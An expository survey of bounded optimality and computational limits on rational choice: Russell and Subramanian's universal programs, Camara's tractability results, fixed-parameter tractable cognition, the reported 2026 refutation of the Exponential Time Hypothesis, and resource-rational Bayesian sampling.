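Even a change in the machine's speed can affect which programs qualify. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules, where a rule's quality is the expected reward from acting on its recommendation. The first rule has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. When a deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

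Suppose the deadline is always 4 seconds. Only the 2-second rule finishes in time, so a program consisting of that rule alone is bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule takes 3.5 seconds and earns 0.7. The old program lacks that rule and would earn 0.2 at any speed. It is therefore not even asymptotically bounded-optimal on the new machine, because that definition makes allowance only for slowness.

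A *universal* program avoids this problem. Russell and Subramanian call a program universally asymptotically bounded-optimal if it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every member of a family of value functions that rank actions identically and differ only in how they treat time. The family might contain a value function for every fixed deadline. In a task like this one, doubling the machine's speed has the same effect as doubling the deadline, so a program that works well for every deadline also works well at every speed.

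To build a universal program, they adapt a method that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The designer finds a good program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. The universal program runs these programs in that order and keeps the best answer so far. None of the three rules finishes within 1 second. The 2-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second rule is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule.

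The method works on a machine four times faster, for two reasons that each contribute a factor of two. Suppose a rival has an answer after *t* seconds on the original machine. The next deadline in the doubling series, *d*, is less than 2*t*, and the program for that deadline must do at least as well as the rival. Before running it, the universal program has to run the programs for all the shorter deadlines, but these add up to less than *d*, because

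$$1+2+4+\dots+\frac d2 = d-1$$

The total is therefore less than 2*d*, and so less than 4*t*. A machine four times faster finishes all of this within *t* seconds, whatever *t* is.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. On the original machine, one of the best programs runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule. It has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7, and one of quality 0.5 from then on. Its expected value is

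$$\frac{(7-2)\times 0.2+(10-7)\times 0.5}{10}=0.25$$

Running the 5-second rule alone is also worth 0.25. On a machine four times faster, the universal program has its first answer after 0.5 seconds and finishes the 7-second rule after 2.75 seconds, so its expected value is

$$\frac{(2.75-0.5)\times 0.2+(10-2.75)\times 0.7}{10}=0.5525$$

On a faster machine, the universal program easily beats the best program on the slower machine, but most of the difference comes from the extra speed. The table compares the two programs on the same machine, with the best program chosen separately for each speed.

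| Program | Original machine | Machine four times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best program for this deadline distribution | 0.25 | 0.5775 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.5525 |

On the original machine, the universal program loses more than a third of the possible value. It wastes 2 seconds repeating a rule, and the 7-second rule would finish only at second 11. On the faster machine, it loses about 4%. A factor of four works for any set of rules, but this example needs less. A machine about 1.3 times faster is enough to bring the universal program up to 0.25, and one 2.2 times faster lets it match every other program at every moment.

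The universal program still needs some information about time. If an alarm announces the deadline, the program can act when it sounds. If each second of delay reduces utility instead, the program needs a way to determine when further computation is no longer worth the delay. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level equal to the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach before acting. The universal program stops when it has an answer at least that good. Whoever sets the level must therefore know what the best program would achieve, so a single universal program can serve many rates of loss only if someone supplies a suitable level for each.

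### When the constant is enormous

Asymptotic bounded optimality puts no limit on *k*, so a program can satisfy it and still be useless in practice. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. If its moves are at least as good as any other program's, it meets the average-case definition with *k* = 10<sup>50</sup>, because it would play them in time on a machine that much faster. On any computer that someone could build, it would run out of time and lose every game.

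Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless *k* were enormous". With the doubling method, *k* is four if each program it runs is exactly optimal for its deadline. If the programs are only asymptotically optimal, *k* is at most four times the largest of their own constants, provided there is a largest one. The method's own contribution is therefore small, but *k* can still be large if the programs' constants are.

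The definition is therefore most useful when someone states the constant *k*. A buyer who knows that a program is "optimal on a machine four times faster" knows roughly how much extra hardware would make up for its imperfections. Knowing only that the program is optimal for some *k* is almost no help. The minimum complexity *n*<sub>0</sub> should be stated too, since an agent may never meet a problem that large.

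### Which problems, and who finds the program

The set of environments is harder to defend as a fact about the agent than the machine is. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, objects that bounded optimality depends on the problems the agent is expected to face, and that there is no obvious criterion for choosing them. His example is an agent that makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and earns a point for each correct one. Many learning methods would fit within its computing limits, but none is best in every domain.

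With the same machine and the same three rules, the best program depends on the assumed range of deadlines. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, running the 5-second rule alone is optimal. If the range is 0 to 6 seconds, the 2-second rule alone is best, and if it is 0 to 20 seconds, the 7-second rule alone is as good as any program.

Das replies that designers should judge an agent on the problems it would face in the real world. This makes the set of environments partly a factual matter, which designers can investigate, though they still have to predict where people will use the agent. Small errors in this prediction do limited harm. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and the designer assigns at most 5% of the probability to the wrong environments, each program's expected utility is off by at most 0.05, so the program that looks best falls short of the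 true best by at most 0.10. Large errors can do much more harm, and they may arise when an agent enters an unfamiliar environment.

The full range of tasks also matters in evaluating an agent. Das points out that an agent that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets has to divide its resources among them. The best program overall may not be the best at any of the three. An observer who tested only its ticket buying could mistake a sensible division of resources for a failure of reasoning.

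Das also objects that finding the best program is usually intractable, so bounded optimality passes the burden of perfect rationality to the designer. Das gives no proof of this, and Russell and Subramanian's results suggest that the difficulty depends on the case. For sequences of rules, a designer can find the best program quickly if deadlines follow a uniform or exponential distribution. If the distribution is arbitrary and the designer can only query it one point at a time, any exact method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Sequences of rules are very simple programs, so a designer is unlikely to find the exact best program for a complex agent.

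A nearly optimal program may be good enough. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn the rules, and estimate their quality, from examples. They prove that if each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate is within 0.02 of the rule's true quality, the resulting program is within 0.05 of the bounded optimum. The 0.02 counts twice because the designer may underrate the best program and overrate the one chosen.

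For problems where no such guarantee is available, Das proposes using the best program anyone has found so far. His test is whether we would let the program make decisions for us. If we would trust it with our own finances, for example, it is a reasonable model of an investor. This is sensible engineering advice, but it replaces a fixed standard with one that changes whenever someone invents a better program. The bounded optimum for a machine and a set of environments stays the same even if nobody knows what it is. Under Das's standard, an agent could count as rational this year and irrational next year without any change in the agent or its surroundings.

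### Limits that come from design or learning

Bounded optimality treats the machine as fixed, but a mind's limits may be the result of a trade-off. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, ask why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel can't follow two conversations at once. A shortage of hardware is an unlikely explanation, and meta-analyses haven't supported the idea that mental effort uses up a limited resource.

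They suggest that the limit is a side effect of learning efficiently. When two tasks share the same neural resources, practice at one can speed up learning of the other, but the tasks interfere if a person tries to do both at once. Separate resources allow the tasks to run together, but each takes longer to learn. Sharing may suit language, since people need to learn it quickly and seldom need to follow two conversations. Vision may favour separation, because people constantly have to recognize faces, places and objects at the same time. Simulations of neural networks support the trade-off, since faster learning can outweigh the disadvantage of doing one task at a time, but they are weaker evidence about why human brains developed as they did.

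Limits can also change within a lifetime. Musslick and Masís write the agent's limits at the next moment as a function of its present limits *B<sub>t</sub>*, its present mental operations *c<sub>t</sub>* and its environment:

$$B_{t+1}=\mathcal{L}(c_t,B_t,E)$$

An agent's choice of what to practise partly determines its future limits. People can learn to do two tasks together with less interference, and can hold more in working memory by grouping items into chunks, though they then recall each item less precisely. Rats will give up immediate rewards to learn faster.

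Bounded optimality can account for learning. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, a program has an internal state that changes as it runs, so one can treat a practised skill as part of that state and only the hardware as the machine. The best program is then the one that learns and acts best over a whole lifetime. They warn that a learning agent with too little memory may never reach a stable best form and may have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change.

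It is harder to decide whether a limit that evolution produced is a constraint or part of the best solution, because the answer depends on the question being asked. Someone advising a person on how to work should take the person's brain as given and look for the best habits it allows. Someone explaining why people can't follow two conversations at once has to let the brain vary and fix something else, such as the time a child has for learning language. The inability is then part of the best solution, though the adviser had to treat it as a constraint. Both can use Russell and Subramanian's formula, but they have to replace *M* with different things. Psychologists who model people as making the best use of limited mental resources must also decide what to hold fixed.

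## Efficient computation as the limit on reasoning

Bounded optimality judges an agent by what one particular machine can do. A much coarser standard lets the agent do anything an ordinary computer could do in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The economist Modibo Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that economists should hold their theories to this standard. If they predict that someone will follow a strategy, they should show that the person both prefers it and could carry it out with the time, memory and data available.

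### Solving and checking

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions about an input. P is the class of questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a road map has a route shorter than 100 kilometres between two towns. NP is the class of questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time, such as whether a round trip of under 1,000 kilometres visits every town on the map. Anyone who has such a trip can prove that the answer is "yes" by adding up the distances, but finding one may be much harder. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> round trips to try.

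A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, theorists usually write a reduction, a fast translation of each input of a known NP-hard problem into an input of the new one. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of clauses like "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

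A small change to a problem can move it between P and the NP-complete class. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) lists finding the shortest path through a network as a problem in P and finding the longest path as NP-complete. Nobody has proved that the NP-complete problems lie outside P, but 88% of theoretical computer scientists polled in 2018 believed this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

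### One limit for every ordinary computer

Polynomial time is appealing because the theorist doesn't have to choose a machine. Under the Invariance Thesis, which Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas formulated in the 1980s, the same problems can be solved in polynomial time on every reasonable machine.

Any time limit finer than polynomial time depends on the type of machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs about *n*² steps to check whether a string of length *n* reads the same in both directions, while a machine with two tapes needs only about *n*. A theorist who allowed agents linear time would therefore have to specify how many tapes the agents have. Computability depends even less on the machine than polynomial time does, but it sets no time limit.

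However, deciding which machines are "reasonable" is a modelling choice. A machine that multiplies numbers of any length in a single step can do an exponential amount of work in a few steps. Theorists exclude it because no physical device could do this, so the thesis is partly a claim about physics and partly a rule about which machines count as reasonable.

Quantum computers make it uncertain whether the limit on efficient computation is the same for every physical machine. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, and no published method does this on an ordinary computer. If none exists, the limit depends on the kind of computer, and a theorist has to say which kind the agent resembles. But most theorists doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they are right, a quantum computer would not let an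 agent make NP-hard choices in polynomial time either, because the reductions used to prove those choices hard can also be run on a quantum computer.

### Many decisions at once

Polynomial time is a loose limit, but it can still rule out a great deal. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) considers an agent that makes many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among assets. Each decision offers a short list of lotteries, and the agent can combine its choices freely. Thirty decisions with two options each take only 60 lotteries to describe but allow about a billion combinations.

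Suppose the agent's utility is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't matter which decision a result comes from. Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, the agent can always maximize expected utility in polynomial time only if its utility is a sum of separate parts:

$$u(x_1,\dots,x_n)=v(x_1)+\dots+v(x_n)$$

An agent with such a utility can make each decision without considering the others. Psychologists call this narrow bracketing and have often observed it in experiments. For an investor who cares only about total income, the condition implies risk neutrality. A risk-averse investor cannot maximize expected utility in every such case unless P = NP.

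The proof is easiest to follow when utility equals the largest single result. Camara's example is someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. In another example, a host is deciding whether to invite Ann and Bob and has three wishes: that at least one of them comes, that Bob comes if Ann does, and that they don't both come. A random draw picks one of the wishes with equal probability. The decision about each guest scores 1 if it is enough on its own to satisfy the wish drawn.

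| Decision | Ann or Bob comes | Bob comes if Ann does | Not both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invite Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Ann out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invite Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave Bob out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The host's utility is the larger of the two payments, so expected utility is the share of wishes that the guest list satisfies. Inviting only Bob gives 1, and every other guest list gives 2/3. An agent that always maximizes expected utility would therefore find the guest list that satisfies the most wishes. With many guests, finding that list is the MAX 2-SAT problem, which is NP-hard. Camara constructs similar lotteries for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate parts.

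The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. If the agent only has to choose between two complete packages, it can calculate the expected utility of each and take the better one, whatever its utility function.

Without symmetry, an agent can allow for some connections between decisions. Someone who values snow boots in Chicago and petrol in Los Angeles can plan the best purchases for each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. In a graph of these connections, each decision is a point, and two points are linked if the values of their decisions affect each other. The graph's Hadwiger number measures how entangled the decisions are. It is the size of the largest group of mutually linked points obtainable by deleting points and links and merging linked points. If it grows no faster than log *n*, where *n* is the number of decisions, the agent can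 maximize expected utility in polynomial time with a modest amount of advice that depends only on *n*. Camara also argues for the converse, that faster growth makes this impossible, but the proof relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

### When consistency costs too much

An agent that can't maximize expected utility exactly might settle for a fixed share of the maximum. Camara proves that, for many utility functions, such an agent can secure that share only by making choices that violate the consistency requirements of expected-utility theory.

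Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total income. One of 100 equally likely events will happen, and the agent faces 98 decisions. In each, it chooses between a payment of 1 in two events, which are the same two for every decision, and a payment of 1 in a single event that no other decision covers. Considered alone, the two-event option is better because it is twice as likely to pay. An agent that brackets narrowly therefore takes it 98 times and has an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

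A greedy agent goes through the decisions in order and makes the best choice given its earlier ones, ignoring those still to come. It takes the two-event option once. After that, a second payment in the same two events would add only about 0.008, while a new event adds 0.01, so it spreads its other 97 choices over different events. Its expected utility is 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99.

For this utility function, the greedy method always obtains at least half of the best possible result. Now suppose an agent chooses in polynomial time and its choices maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, even one that differs from its real aims. The share of the best result that any such agent can guarantee falls to zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy agent's choices fit no such utility function, so an observer who tests for consistency would call it irrational even though it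 is more successful.

This is a strong argument against treating the expected-utility axioms as the definition of rationality for an agent with limits. It depends on measuring success by the worst case, which ranks a method that guarantees half above one that usually does better but guarantees less. Camara partly answers this objection with an agent that runs both its consistent method and the greedy one and keeps the better result. This agent never does worse than it would with the consistent method alone, and it is still inconsistent.

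### Tractable cognition

Cognitive scientists apply a similar limit to the mind. Under the tractable cognition thesis, a theory of what the mind computes is plausible only if a brain with limited resources could compute it. Many of them take this to mean computable in polynomial time. Iris van Rooij argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that this requirement may exclude true theories, and she proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead.

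A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some feature of the input, with size *k*, accounts for all of the explosive growth. The running time must be at most

$$f(k)\times n^{c}$$

where *f* can be any computable function and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *k*. If *f(k)* is 2<sup>*k*</sup> and *c* is 1, an input of size 1,000 with *k* = 10 takes about a million steps. A method that takes *n<sup>k</sup>* steps doesn't qualify, and needs 10<sup>30</sup> steps for the same input. Camara's method for entangled decisions belongs to this family, since its running time is exponential only in how entangled the decisions are.

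The fixed-parameter version fits minds better, because people may handle a hard problem well whenever the feature that makes it hard is small in daily life. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on how people form categories, understand sentences and reason about one another, and describes several cases where the polynomial-time thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version holds. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks that people found harder were not the ones classified as harder in complexity theory.

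The fixed-parameter version involves more choices, since the theorist has to pick the feature, show that it is small in practice, and decide what growth is acceptable. *A Note On Tractability and AI* accepts exponential growth in the feature if its size is guaranteed to be small, but warns that calling every such problem efficiently solvable "requires some judgement". These choices are easier to defend than a choice of machine, because researchers can measure how large the feature is in the situations people face. But if theorists could search without restriction for a suitable feature, the thesis would be nearly impossible to refute.

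### A record of purchases

In consumer theory, the polynomial-time limit may have no observable effect. Maximizing a given utility function can be NP-hard for a shopper. But in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove that if any utility function explains a finite record of what a shopper bought at various prices, so does one that the shopper could maximize in polynomial time.

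The economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 work suggests why, at least for goods that people can buy in any quantity. If a record of purchases fits some shopper who always wants more, it also fits one whose utility is the smallest of finitely many linear functions. Finding the best affordable basket for that shopper is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Liu makes the related point that problems in consumer theory can be computationally hard because the utility function is written in a complicated way.

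Camara reaches the opposite conclusion because the model has to cover more choices. Echenique and colleagues only have to explain a fixed set of purchases, so they can pick a convenient utility function afterwards. Camara's agent needs a rule for every menu it might face, including every choice between two lotteries, and those choices reveal its utility function almost completely. Computational limits therefore don't affect what an economist can find in a record of purchases, but they greatly affect what a theory can claim about unobserved choices. An observer trying to work out someone's preferences from past behaviour more often has a fixed record to explain.

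### Single problems and large exponents

The polynomial-time standard does not depend on the machine because it places no limit on any individual problem. An agent can memorize the best choice for any finite collection of menus, just as a program that only has to print one digit of π can store that digit, so a polynomial-time limit never makes a particular choice irrational. Camara accepts this and treats tractability as a restriction on how choices vary across all menus.

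A polynomial bound also doesn't mean that a method is usable. A method that takes *n*<sup>100</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup> for an input of length 2, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. A method that takes 1.01<sup>*n*</sup> steps is exponential, but it needs only about 21,000 steps for an input of length 1,000. Camara replies that an ideal of tractability should err towards permitting too much, since the aim is to exclude only behaviour that seems impossible for anyone. This is reasonable for proving that an agent can't do something, but it is a poor guide to the agent's actual abilities, because even adding two long numbers is hard for a person.

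Critics also object that the standard depends on a method's slowest case. Camara describes a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and guess whenever it has no answer. This agent always meets its time limit and is right at least 99% of the time, so Camara blames the definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. The reply succeeds, but it makes a hardness theorem evidence against perfect maximization, not against good performance on typical problems. Hamilton and colleagues likewise urge social scientists to look beyond the worst case.

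### How the input is written

Whether an agent can solve a problem in polynomial time depends on how the input is written, because polynomial time is defined relative to the input's length. In Camara's model, a description of 30 two-way decisions lists 60 lotteries. If the description instead listed all of the roughly one billion combinations, an agent could find the best one by reading through the list, in time proportional to its length. For *n* decisions, the problem is NP-hard with the short description and solvable in polynomial time with the long one, though the agent has the same options in both cases.

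A description can also make an easy choice hard. Camara imagines a holding company that offers an investor shares in its trucking businesses. The company could state the profits directly, or say that they will be high if a certain set of towns has a delivery route of length *k*. In the second case, the investor would have to solve a travelling-salesman problem to find out what the shares are worth. Camara requires menus to come in a simple, systematic form. This strengthens the result, because the choices remain hard even when nobody is hiding anything.

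The same issue arises with numbers, as in the earlier case of factoring by trial division. The knapsack problem is to choose the items with the most total value without exceeding a weight limit. It is NP-hard when the weights are written in ordinary digits, but solvable in polynomial time when a weight of 20,000 is written as 20,000 strokes.

For linear programming, this dependence has largely disappeared. A linear program asks for the best value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Polynomial-time methods have existed since 1979, but the bounds on how many arithmetic steps they take grew with the number of digits in the prices and quantities. In November 2026 OpenAI released a *strongly* polynomial algorithm, for which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Sophie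 Huiberts, an optimization researcher, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in the field. Each multiplication still takes longer when the numbers are longer, but a theorist who measures an agent's computation in arithmetic steps no longer has to specify how precisely the agent writes its numbers. Afriat's shopper, for example, can now find the best basket in the same number of steps whether prices are in dollars or in millionths of a cent.

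### Results that rest on conjectures

Most hardness results in this literature also depend on a conjecture, and one of the most popular was refuted in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the claim that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for formulas with *n* variables, where *c* is some positive constant. In Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company published a faster method that an internal Claude model had found without human input. OpenAI separately published one whose running time, ignoring smaller factors, is

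$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

An asymptotic conjecture can fail, along with theorems about rational choice that depend on it, while every choice that actual agents could face stays as hard as before. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the programs that engineers already use for such problems.

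Results that assumed ETH have lost their support, but Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they may still be true. One of Fortnow's examples is finding *k* people in a group of *n* who all know each other. Trying every set of *k* takes about *n<sup>k</sup>* steps, and ETH implied that no method could do much better. This was a reason to believe the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, so it also bears on which theories of cognition van Rooij's thesis would exclude.

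Camara's paper is a good test because its theorems assume different conjectures. The theorem on symmetric utility needs only P ≠ NP, so the new algorithms don't affect it. The claim that the Hadwiger number can't grow faster than log *n* assumes a stronger form of ETH, in which 3-SAT stays hard even with some advice that depends only on the size of the formula. The new algorithms need no advice, so they refute this form as well.

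Part of the claim can be recovered. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the assumption that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power *n<sup>c</sup>* steps. If this holds even with advice, Camara's argument still limits the Hadwiger number, but to some fixed power of log *n* instead of log *n*.

Camara states the conflict between consistency and good results under the assumption that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time method even with advice, usually written NP ⊄ P/poly. The new algorithms don't contradict that assumption, but one step of the proof uses the log *n* limit from the theorem that relied on ETH. That step can instead use a weaker limit that Camara derives from NP ⊄ P/poly, which is that the Hadwiger number can't keep pace with any fixed power of *n*. The guaranteed share of the best result then still falls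 to zero, though the proof no longer establishes quite the same rate.

The table sorts these results together with two from earlier sections.

| Result | Assumption | Status after the refutation of ETH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camara: symmetric utility must be a sum of separate parts | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Camara: Hadwiger number at most about log *n* | ETH with advice | Support lost |
| Camara: a fast method when decisions are only slightly entangled | None | Unaffected |
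| Camara: consistent, fast agents can do arbitrarily badly | NP ⊄ P/poly | Holds, with a change to the proof |
| Echenique and colleagues: a fast shopper fits any record that fits a maximizer | None | Unaffected |
| Liu: the best action after a signal can be hard to find | P ≠ PP | Unaffected |
| Ahunbay and colleagues: avoiding worst replies can be hard | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |

The results that lost support relied on a finer distinction than the one between polynomial and non-polynomial time. Other such distinctions changed in the same month. Gasarch reports that Anthropic found a method for 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. Theorists had long believed that no method could improve on the exponent 2. Ignoring constant factors, the new method halves the work only when the list has at least 2<sup>1250</sup> numbers.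 A definition of rational agents based on exact exponents would have had to change because of this discovery, but not one that counts all polynomial methods as tractable.

P ≠ NP could also be false. If someone found a method for 3-SAT that took *n*<sup>100</sup> steps, Camara's theorem on symmetric utility would lose its support, but investors could do nothing new, because that is too many steps to carry out in practice. The reductions behind these theorems, however, don't depend on a conjecture. Camara proves that anyone who could always maximize a symmetric utility that isn't a sum of separate parts could also solve MAX 2-SAT with only polynomial extra work. This holds whether the agent is a person, a Turing machine or a quantum computer, so a theorist can compare the difficulty of two tasks without knowing how difficult either one is.

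## Approximating Bayesian reasoning

Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely that hypothesis makes the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. People's judgments often fit this model well, at least on average. In a 2006 experiment by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, people estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median estimate closely matched that of a Bayesian who knows how long real cakes take.

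Nobody could follow Bayes' rule exactly in daily life. Just six variables can be linked by cause and effect in over 3 million ways, and a Bayesian has to weigh them all. Some cognitive scientists therefore keep Bayesian inference as the ideal and explain what people do as the best approximation people can manage.

### The formula and its free parts

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people and add a computation price. They define the best heuristic, or mental procedure, for a brain *B* as

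$$h^{*}=\underset{h\in H_B}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]\Big)$$

The theorist has to specify every part of this formula. The table lists the parts and their values in an example worked out below.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *H<sub>B</sub>* | Heuristics the brain can run | Follow the majority of *k* samples |
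| *u* | Value of the result | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| *s*<sub>0</sub> | What the person observes and believes at the start | Evidence about two options |
| *E* | The environment | One option is right with probability 0.7 |
| *t<sub>h</sub>*, *ρ* | Time taken and mental resources tied up | The number of samples |
| *λ* | Price per unit of time and resources | A fixed price per sample |

Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and childhood development have already done most of the work of solving the formula, so a person only has to run the resulting heuristic. Because nobody knows the environment perfectly, they also give a version of the formula that averages over the environments a person might be in, given what the person has learned from experience and evolution.

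A resource-rational analysis has five steps. The theorist describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, proposes a class of algorithms and the resources they use, finds the best algorithm in that class, and compares its predictions with data. If the predictions are wrong, the theorist revises the description of the problem or the assumed limits and starts again.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, also look for the best program that a limited mind could run, but they include the limits in the description of the machine. They distinguish the environment the mind has adapted to from the one a scientist tests it in. For example, John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that forgetting is optimal because people are less likely to need a memory as it gets older. The same forgetting can look like a defect in a laboratory test where people have to recall old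 and new items equally often.

### One sample or three

Bayesian statisticians often approximate a posterior by sampling, which means drawing hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probability. They typically draw hundreds or thousands. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, argue that when each sample takes time, a person may do best by drawing just one.

Take a driver who must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Each sample is one imagined state of the traffic, in which one route is faster. Suppose that the bridge is faster with posterior probability 0.7. A perfect Bayesian always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time. A driver who follows the majority of *k* samples takes the bridge with some probability *q*, and is right with probability

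$$0.7\,q+0.3\,(1-q)$$

With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and the driver is right 58% of the time. With three, *q* is the chance that at least two favour the bridge, which is 0.784, and accuracy rises to 61.4%. An even number of samples is never worth taking, because a tie forces the driver to guess. The table subtracts a penalty for each sample, expressed as a fraction of what is at stake.

| Samples | Accuracy | Net at 0.01 per sample | Net at 0.02 per sample | Net at 0.10 per sample |
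| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.560 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.554 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.585 | 0.535 | 0.135 |

Taking three samples instead of one raises accuracy by 0.034, so one sample is better than three if the penalty per sample is more than about 0.017. If the penalty is above 0.08, the driver should guess without sampling.

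The driver doesn't know that the probability is 0.7, and so has to choose *k* for a range of cases. If every probability is equally likely, the average accuracy for an odd number of samples is

$$\frac34-\frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

This gives 0.667 for one sample, 0.700 for three and 0.714 for five, while a perfect Bayesian would average 0.75. One sample again beats three when the penalty per sample is above about 0.017. The advice to take few samples therefore doesn't depend on the probability in the example. However, a driver who expected most choices to be near 0.7 would guess at a lower penalty than one who expected many easy choices.

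A person who takes one sample chooses the bridge 70% of the time instead of always. Psychologists have often observed this pattern, which they call probability matching. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples people seemed to use in 25 earlier experiments. The number tended to be higher where choosing well was worth more money, as the formula predicts. The correlation was 0.61, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

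The cake experiment fits too, since individual answers varied about as much as the posterior distribution, as if each person had imagined one or a few cakes. But Mozer, Pashler and Homaei point out that the match with Bayesian predictions comes from averaging over many people, and they offer a simple heuristic in which each person knows only a few instances. Someone who remembers two cakes would give similar answers to someone who knows the full distribution but samples it twice. Vul and colleagues favour sampling because a person's repeated guesses become less alike as more time passes between them, which is hard to explain if the person relies on the same two remembered cakes each time.

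Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, denies that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense of the word. This objection has some numerical support. At a probability of 0.7, deciding from a single sample gets only 40% of the improvement over guessing that a perfect Bayesian would get. One sample can still be the best choice, but only because the accuracy gained from more samples doesn't justify the effort of drawing them.

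### How the price and the method change the answer

Vul and colleagues weigh the benefit of extra samples against the time they take. If acting takes as long as drawing *r* samples, an agent that draws *k* samples per decision receives its average payoff once in the time it takes to draw *r* + *k* samples. Suppose again that every probability is equally likely. If mistakes carry no penalty, drawing one sample gives a higher payoff per unit of time than drawing three whenever *r* is below 39. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, this holds only when *r* is below 9. Vul and colleagues suggest that an *r* near 10 is reasonable for most experiments, which last a few seconds per trial, but call this speculation. At that value, whether one sample is best depends on the penalty for mistakes.

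The result is less sensitive to the stopping rule. An agent that stops as soon as two samples agree is exactly as accurate as one that always takes three, but in the driver's case it needs only 2.42 samples on average. The penalty per sample above which taking just one is better therefore rises from 0.017 to 0.024. Vul and colleagues tried two flexible stopping rules and found that the best number of samples hardly changed. The number of options matters more. With 32 options and a very small penalty per sample, the best number of samples was as high as 75.

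The assumption that the mind samples at all makes a larger difference. If each sample reduces utility by 0.02, an agent that could calculate the posterior exactly for a smaller reduction than seven samples would cause should do so. Lieder and Griffiths give counting and recalling as examples of operations the mind may have, and applying Bayes' theorem as one it may lack. The case for taking one sample therefore depends partly on leaving exact calculation out of *H<sub>B</sub>*.

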